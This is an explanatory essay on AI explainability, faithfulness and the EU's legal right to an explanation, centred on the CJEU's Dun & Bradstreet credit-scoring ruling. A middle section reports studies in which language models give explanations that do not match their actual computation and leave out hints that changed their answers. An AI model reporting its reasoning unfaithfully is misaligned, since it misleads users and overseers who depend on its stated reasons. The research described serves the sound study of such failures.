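Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four participants. The grandmasters may also have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves. The researchers doubt the latter because players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. The researchers could have tested it by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They ran that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with people.

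The grandmasters seem to have learned something that nobody can state. In two puzzles for one concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, a queen in one and a pawn in the other. Schut and colleagues describe the moves in detail but admit that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. The grandmasters' training comes close to the teaching that Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires, but it lacks the written rule that even the strong criterion requires. A grandmaster who had learned the concept could choose the right move more often but couldn't give a forum the reason for it.

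### When the stated reason is not the real one

Language models can easily give reasons for their outputs, but those reasons may not describe what happened. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the output. Anthropic asked whether Claude's written reasoning shows the steps it actually took, or whether Claude is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

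Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple example of an unfaithful explanation in 2025, when they traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the approximate sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

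The model need not be trying to deceive anyone. During training, it could have learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned separately how to do them. The trace covers only part of the model's computation, so Lindsey and colleagues' account may also be incomplete, but it is hard to reconcile with carrying the 1.

Testing whether people could understand the explanation would not have shown that it was false. Anyone who knows the school method can use it to predict the model's answer to every sum the model gets right. The two methods might give different predictions about the model's mistakes, but to check, someone would have to collect those mistakes and know what to look for.

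### Planting a reason and looking for it

Tracing a computation is slow, so researchers often test faithfulness by supplying a cause themselves. They use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C.
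3. If the model changes its answer to the one in the hint, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = changed answers where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

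Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, which makes 12 × 498 × 7 = 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rates varied widely:

| What Young measured | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
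| Hints that appeal to consistency, all models | 35.5% |
| Hints that appeal to agreeing with the user, all models | 53.9% |

A model's family and training method were better predictors than its size of how often it acknowledged the hints that changed its answers. The best result is much higher than those from 2025, but even that model failed to acknowledge about one in ten of these hints.

These figures also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Methods can disagree, for example, about a chain of thought that mentions that the user prefers C but then argues for C on other grounds. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is therefore unwise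 to rank two models whose rates are close, though the 50-point gap between the best and worst models is probably real.

Young also found keywords referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The final answers may also leave out the hint because they are shorter. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

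The rate at which a model acknowledges hints also varies with the kind of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the way a cue reaches the model also matters. A good score on one set of hints is therefore weak evidence that a model will acknowledge other influences, such as an applicant's name or postcode.

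Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes checking whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other language models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

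All these methods are better at exposing a false explanation than at confirming a true one. A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint would pass the test as faithful even if it left out something else that mattered.

### Which failures people can notice

An explanation can be comprehensible without being faithful, or faithful without being comprehensible:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
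| **Comprehensible** | The two-fact formula for apartment prices | The school method as an explanation of how Claude added 36 and 59 |
| **Not comprehensible** | A record of every multiplication in a large network | Pages of graduate-level chemistry, shown to a layperson, that omit the hint behind the answer |

Both qualities come in degrees, and people sometimes have to give up a little of one for the other. Suppose a lender's model considers 30 facts about an applicant, and two of them account for nearly all of the decision. A letter that names only those two is less faithful than a full list, but more useful to the applicant.

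The applicant will usually notice if they can't understand an explanation. If the lender sends a file of network weights, for example, the applicant can ask for something better or find someone to help. People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation, but they can check by trying to use it. If they can't say what change to the application might have led to a different result, they have not understood it well enough.

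An unfaithful explanation is much harder to notice. Suppose the lender writes that it refused the loan because of two missed payments, when the model would have accepted the same person at a different address. The applicant can confirm that they missed the payments, but not that this caused the refusal. If they then paid every bill on time for two years and the lender refused them again, they still couldn't be sure that the first letter was wrong, because their finances and the model could both have changed.

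To find out, someone has to submit the same application with a different address and see whether the decision changes. Young did this with hints, and researchers used the same logic inside the network when they edited the Sokoban agent's plan. A lender can run such a test in seconds, and so can a regulator with access to the model. Applicants who compare their letters might notice that people with similar finances get different results in different neighbourhoods, but a single applicant has only one letter. Even an applicant with a legal right to an explanation has to trust that it is true unless someone with access to the model has checked.

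## Comprehensibility as a standard in place of transparency

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a company must give someone turned down by an automated system an explanation that the person can understand, which is different from requiring disclosure. Comprehensibility here means the degree to which a stated audience can understand a system or an explanation well enough to use that understanding. The ruling makes comprehensibility a legal duty in one kind of case, and there is an argument for making it the general standard in place of transparency.

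### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it owed her no further information because of a trade secret.

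The company that scored the applicant's credit had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the operator had refused her on the grounds that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, then declared that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again. This time the court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert listed:

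- the personal data behind each factor in her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different people receive the same value
- the scores that the same rule gave other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and scholars had disagreed for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of a law's introduction and is not binding by itself.

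The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, whose main purpose is to let them state their view of a decision and contest it. They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and a company can't excuse itself by pointing out how complicated its system is. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

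If a company wants to withhold an explanation to protect what it considers a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so it must be true as well as clear. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score the customer received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. But the court did not adopt the expert's list. The customer still has no sure way to check what the company tells her, though a regulator can check, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs.

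*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubted that such a right would be effective, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. An earlier CJEU ruling had narrowed this gap. Under that ruling, a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*.

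### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article could help someone whose application a loan officer refused after consulting a score.

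Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it would add little for the phone customer, who already has that right under the GDPR. Górski argues that it doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive provides its own right to a clear and comprehensible explanation. For other decisions, such as hiring, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, suggests that the CJEU's ruling could help determine what Article 86 requires.

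On a plain reading, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, although the date is hard to establish. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave that date, which is when the AI Act began to apply in general. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that this postponed the requirements for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but kept the general date. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, says that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

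In practice they may not be able to use it yet, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The amended Act also leaves out high-risk systems that were on the market before those sections apply, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If these provisions limit Article 86 too, it may apply to almost nothing before December 2027, and a private company that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under it.

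### What the customer could do with each kind of information

The judgment does not give Dun & Bradstreet's formula, so suppose it worked as follows. The company scores each customer from 0 to 100 on age, neighbourhood and time at their current address, and takes the average. The operator refuses anyone who averages below 50. This customer has 100 for age, 10 for neighbourhood and 25 for time at her address:

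(100 + 10 + 25) / 3 = 45

The statement that all three factors have equal weight would then be true, and no use to her at all. The company could give her other things instead:

| What she receives | What she could do | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The source code | Ask an expert to find the averaging rule | Her own scores, unless she also had her data and the tables that turn data into scores |
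| Her data | Correct a wrong address | Whether her address made any difference |
| A counterfactual explanation | See a change that would have got her the contract | Whether other changes would have worked too |
| A short account of the rule, with her three scores | Work out all such changes, and object to the use of her neighbourhood | Why her neighbourhood gets only 10, and whether the account is true |

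Górski describes cases in several EU countries in which people used the GDPR to demand source code or scoring formulas. Courts have generally let companies describe the logic at a high level and withhold the code and exact parameters. In Górski's view, even the code, weights and training data together would not give a consumer knowledge she could act on, because someone would still have to connect them to her case.

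A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A company can find one by running its model on altered versions of the application, so it doesn't need to know how the model works inside. If x is the customer's real data, the search looks for altered data x′ that minimises:

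λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y is the score she needed, and λ is a number large enough to force these two scores close together. The distance d(x, x′) is the sum of the changes to each factor, each divided by how much that factor typically varies between people.

Our customer needs 15 more points. Her age score is already at the maximum, so the points must come from her neighbourhood or her time at the address. Suppose neighbourhood scores typically differ from the middle value by 30 points, and scores for time at an address by 10. The two distances are then 15/30 = 0.5 and 15/10 = 1.5. The search picks the smaller distance, and she learns that she would have got the contract if she had lived in a slightly better-rated neighbourhood.

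If the company only mentioned things that customers can easily change, she would learn that she should have stayed at her address longer. Both statements are true, but this one tells her how to get a contract in future, while the one about her neighbourhood gives her grounds for a complaint, since a neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity. A company that is allowed to choose which to send has an obvious reason to send the harmless one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would help.

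CDBF also endorses this kind of explanation. The short account of the rule would still serve our customer better, because she could derive every counterfactual from it. But that account is possible only because the invented rule is so simple. If a trained network had combined 300 factors, the company could still give her an exact counterfactual, but any short account of the whole rule would be approximate.

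### The case for comprehensibility

The customer's case supports each step of an argument for judging explanations by whether people can use them:

1. The company owes her an explanation so that she can do something with it. The CJEU tied the right to stating her view and contesting the decision.
2. She can't use what she doesn't understand. Nobody could contest "equal weighting" without knowing what was weighted and what she scored.
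3. A company can disclose everything and leave her understanding nothing, for example by sending the weights of a large network.
4. Researchers can measure whether people understand an explanation.

So whether the company has done its duty should depend on what people in her position can do with the explanation, not on how much the company has released.

The first step holds for explanations to individuals, but people also want disclosure for other reasons, such as finding pirated books in training data. The argument therefore gives no reason to stop publishing information.

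Hiring an expert to understand the code is a reasonable answer to the second step when a company's whole business is at stake, but few customers would pay for one over a €10 phone contract. This customer did continue her case, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after her first court victory.

The last step matters because without it, comprehensibility would be a matter of opinion, and companies could meet the standard by declaring their own letters clear.

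The argument doesn't address whether an explanation is true. A clear explanation can be false, so comprehensibility can't be the whole standard. The CJEU's words "actually applied" add the requirement that the explanation be true.

### Comprehensible to whom?

Górski concludes, much as Zednik did, that no single explanation suits everyone. In research Górski cites, lawyers looked at the output of popular explanation tools, which marked the passages of a text that had most influenced the system. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the markings.

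Comprehensibility could serve as a legal standard even though a company can't know in advance what each customer will understand, because the law already contains duties that depend on the reader. The GDPR requires clear and plain language, particularly in information addressed to a child, which makes sense only if companies consider who will be reading. A regulator could make the duty more definite by having a company test its letters on a sample of customers. If most of them couldn't say what would have changed the decision, the company would have to rewrite the letter.

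An average can hide people who understood nothing, such as a customer who reads German poorly. A better letter may not help them. The GDPR also gives people the right to have a human review many of these decisions, and a conversation, unlike a letter, can adjust to the listener.

### When a simple account misleads

A more serious objection is that people can only understand explanations that leave things out. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, argues that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it becomes. In one example, a network judges a mortgage application on a hundred features. Listing all hundred with the network's weights would be accurate but useless. Naming the top one or two is easy to follow, but the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without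 them.

Courts have accepted simplifications that carry this risk. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. Income might count for half of the score on average, but a particular applicant might be refused because of their credit history. A letter that gave only the averages, though accurate, would mislead that applicant about the reason for the refusal.

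Yampolskiy conflates explanations that are false with explanations that are true but incomplete. For example, "You would have got the contract with 15 more points for your neighbourhood" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by running it once. So a company can often give a short explanation without saying anything false, if it makes a narrow claim instead of roughly summarising the whole model.

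This reply works less well if the system relies on something that people have no words for. People can understand a counterfactual about a neighbourhood because they know what a neighbourhood is. But even the researchers could not say exactly what AlphaZero's unusual chess sacrifices had in common. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with future systems far more capable than people, and such cases might be normal for those systems.

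### The price of a simpler model

If companies must give comprehensible explanations, they may have to use simpler models, which might make more mistakes. A bank with a less accurate model will refuse more applicants who would have repaid, so a requirement meant to protect applicants by giving them clearer explanations could also harm some of them.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that this loss of accuracy is often a myth. Where the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of past offences, Rudin finds that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. The best-known example is a rule for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these is true, and otherwise predicts none:

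- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this rule was about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS program. Rudin expects such results more generally because, for many datasets, a great many different models are almost equally accurate, and among so many there is probably at least one that people can read.

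Finding an accurate interpretable model can take a lot of computing and expert effort, as Rudin acknowledges, and a company that profits from a secret model has little reason to look for one. But credit scoring seems a favourable case. Górski notes research showing that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, so a duty to explain may be only a small burden on them.

Rudin's argument is much weaker for systems that handle images or text. Nobody has a three-line rule that can navigate an unfamiliar website, so the choice is between using an opaque agent built on a language model and not using an agent for that job. A standard of comprehensibility is then a reason to keep such agents away from certain decisions.

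### A clear rule can still be a bad one

Anyone can understand Rudin's rule, so anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record. Many people would object to that prediction, and understanding the rule does not answer their objection.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish a model that is too complicated to understand from one that is understandable but makes no intuitive sense. Suppose the phone company gave lower scores to people who applied after midnight. The customer would understand that rule at once but would still want to know why the hour should count against her. Perhaps late applicants miss more payments, but the rule doesn't show this. Like Kroll, Selbst and Barocas look for the answer in the decisions of the people who built the model, and they think companies should document those decisions.

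Górski goes further and argues that consumers need justifications more than technical explanations. People expect a judge to justify a decision with the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with an account of the judge's brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to give reasons for the decision, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should too. Official guidelines on the GDPR are already a step in this direction, since under them companies should explain why they consider the data relevant.

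Justifications can also mislead, because people can write a good argument for a decision they made for quite different reasons. Górski accepts this gap between how people reach decisions and how they defend them, and even suggests that language models could draft justifications, with safeguards against false statements. That may be harmless if the only question is whether the refusal was defensible. But if the customer suspects discrimination, she needs to know the real cause, and a persuasive justification could hide it.

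Selbst and Barocas's objection shows that a decision can be comprehensible and still unfair. This is a limit of the standard, but it hardly supports disclosing source code instead, because someone who has only the code is even less able to tell whether the rule is fair.

### Reliability instead of reasons

Some philosophers think we should demand proof that a system works instead of an explanation of how it works. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although nobody is sure why it works. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors, whereas careful trials can show that a treatment works even if nobody understands why. London would apply the same test to AI and require evidence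 that a system is accurate for the specific purpose doctors will use it for.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma suggest that such evidence might include formal checks on the software, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment. They argue that this evidence can justify trusting an opaque algorithm's results, but that a trustworthy result alone does not entitle a doctor to act, because a treatment must also suit the patient's values.

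Reliability probably matters more than explanation to a patient choosing between two ways of reading a scan, because she and her doctor both want the right diagnosis. If the opaque system misses fewer tumours, a clear explanation of the less accurate method would do little to reassure her.

The phone customer is in a different position. Suppose tests showed that the credit assessment was right about 97 of every 100 people. Of 100,000 customers, it would still be wrong about 3,000, and she could not tell from the figure whether she was one of them. She has reason to think she might be, because the company had told her that her credit was very good. An explanation could show that the operator had used a different profile, or somebody else's debts. The better a system performs overall, the less reason its owner has to look for such an error unless the person affected can point to it.

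A reliable prediction can also rest on something the company is not allowed to consider. London's argument is strong where everyone agrees on what counts as a correct result and the people affected mainly want it to be correct, but it is weaker where a person has a right to dispute the grounds for a decision.

### A double standard for machines

The other main challenge, raised by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), is that we ask more of machines than of people. When a loan officer refuses an application, we accept an explanation of what the officer believed and was trying to do, without asking for a brain scan. They argue that it is unreasonable to demand the inner workings of an algorithm when we accept much less from people whose decisions matter just as much.

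People's explanations of themselves are also unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. A loan officer who sincerely cites two missed payments as the reason for refusing a loan may likewise be mistaken.

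The charge succeeds against anyone who demands a complete trace of a system's calculations, but the CJEU required only the sort of account that a competent official could give. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly argues that the GDPR as a whole only reflects our existing demand that human agents be able to justify their decisions to some extent.

There are also good reasons to expect more of machines than of people in some respects. A stated reason is much easier to check when it comes from a model, because a company can rerun the model with one fact changed but can't make a loan officer forget an application and judge it afresh. One model may also decide every application a company receives and will repeat the same mistake each time, while a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer handles.

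An officer's stated reason is useful even when they are wrong about their own motives. If they refuse one applicant for two missed payments, we can ask why they accepted another with three. We also rely on appeals, written records and comparisons between cases because we don't trust people's accounts of themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's results give us reason to be equally suspicious of a company's explanation, and to check it where we can.

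### How much of this is about words

Much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used "transparency" in the same way. Here it has meant disclosure, but *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo, Taddeo and colleagues, 2016) treats the accessibility and comprehensibility of information as main components of transparency. Some philosophers now define transparency by its audience and purpose. On their definition, it exists only when people can get relevant information, understand it and use it for what they need, so a company that publishes unreadable code has not been transparent.

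EU law leans towards the wider meaning of transparency. The CJEU derived the duty to be intelligible from the GDPR's transparency requirement, so a lawyer might say the court enforced transparency rather than replacing it. David Heald made much the same point by distinguishing nominal from effective transparency, a distinction Koops borrowed in 2013.

But agreeing on definitions would not settle the whole dispute, because someone would still have to turn a model's behaviour into something the customer can use. If transparency includes comprehension, the company has to do that work and can fail at it, rather than publishing its files and leaving the work to her, as it could if transparency meant disclosure. Under the CJEU's ruling, a credit agency that published all its code would still have to give her an explanation.
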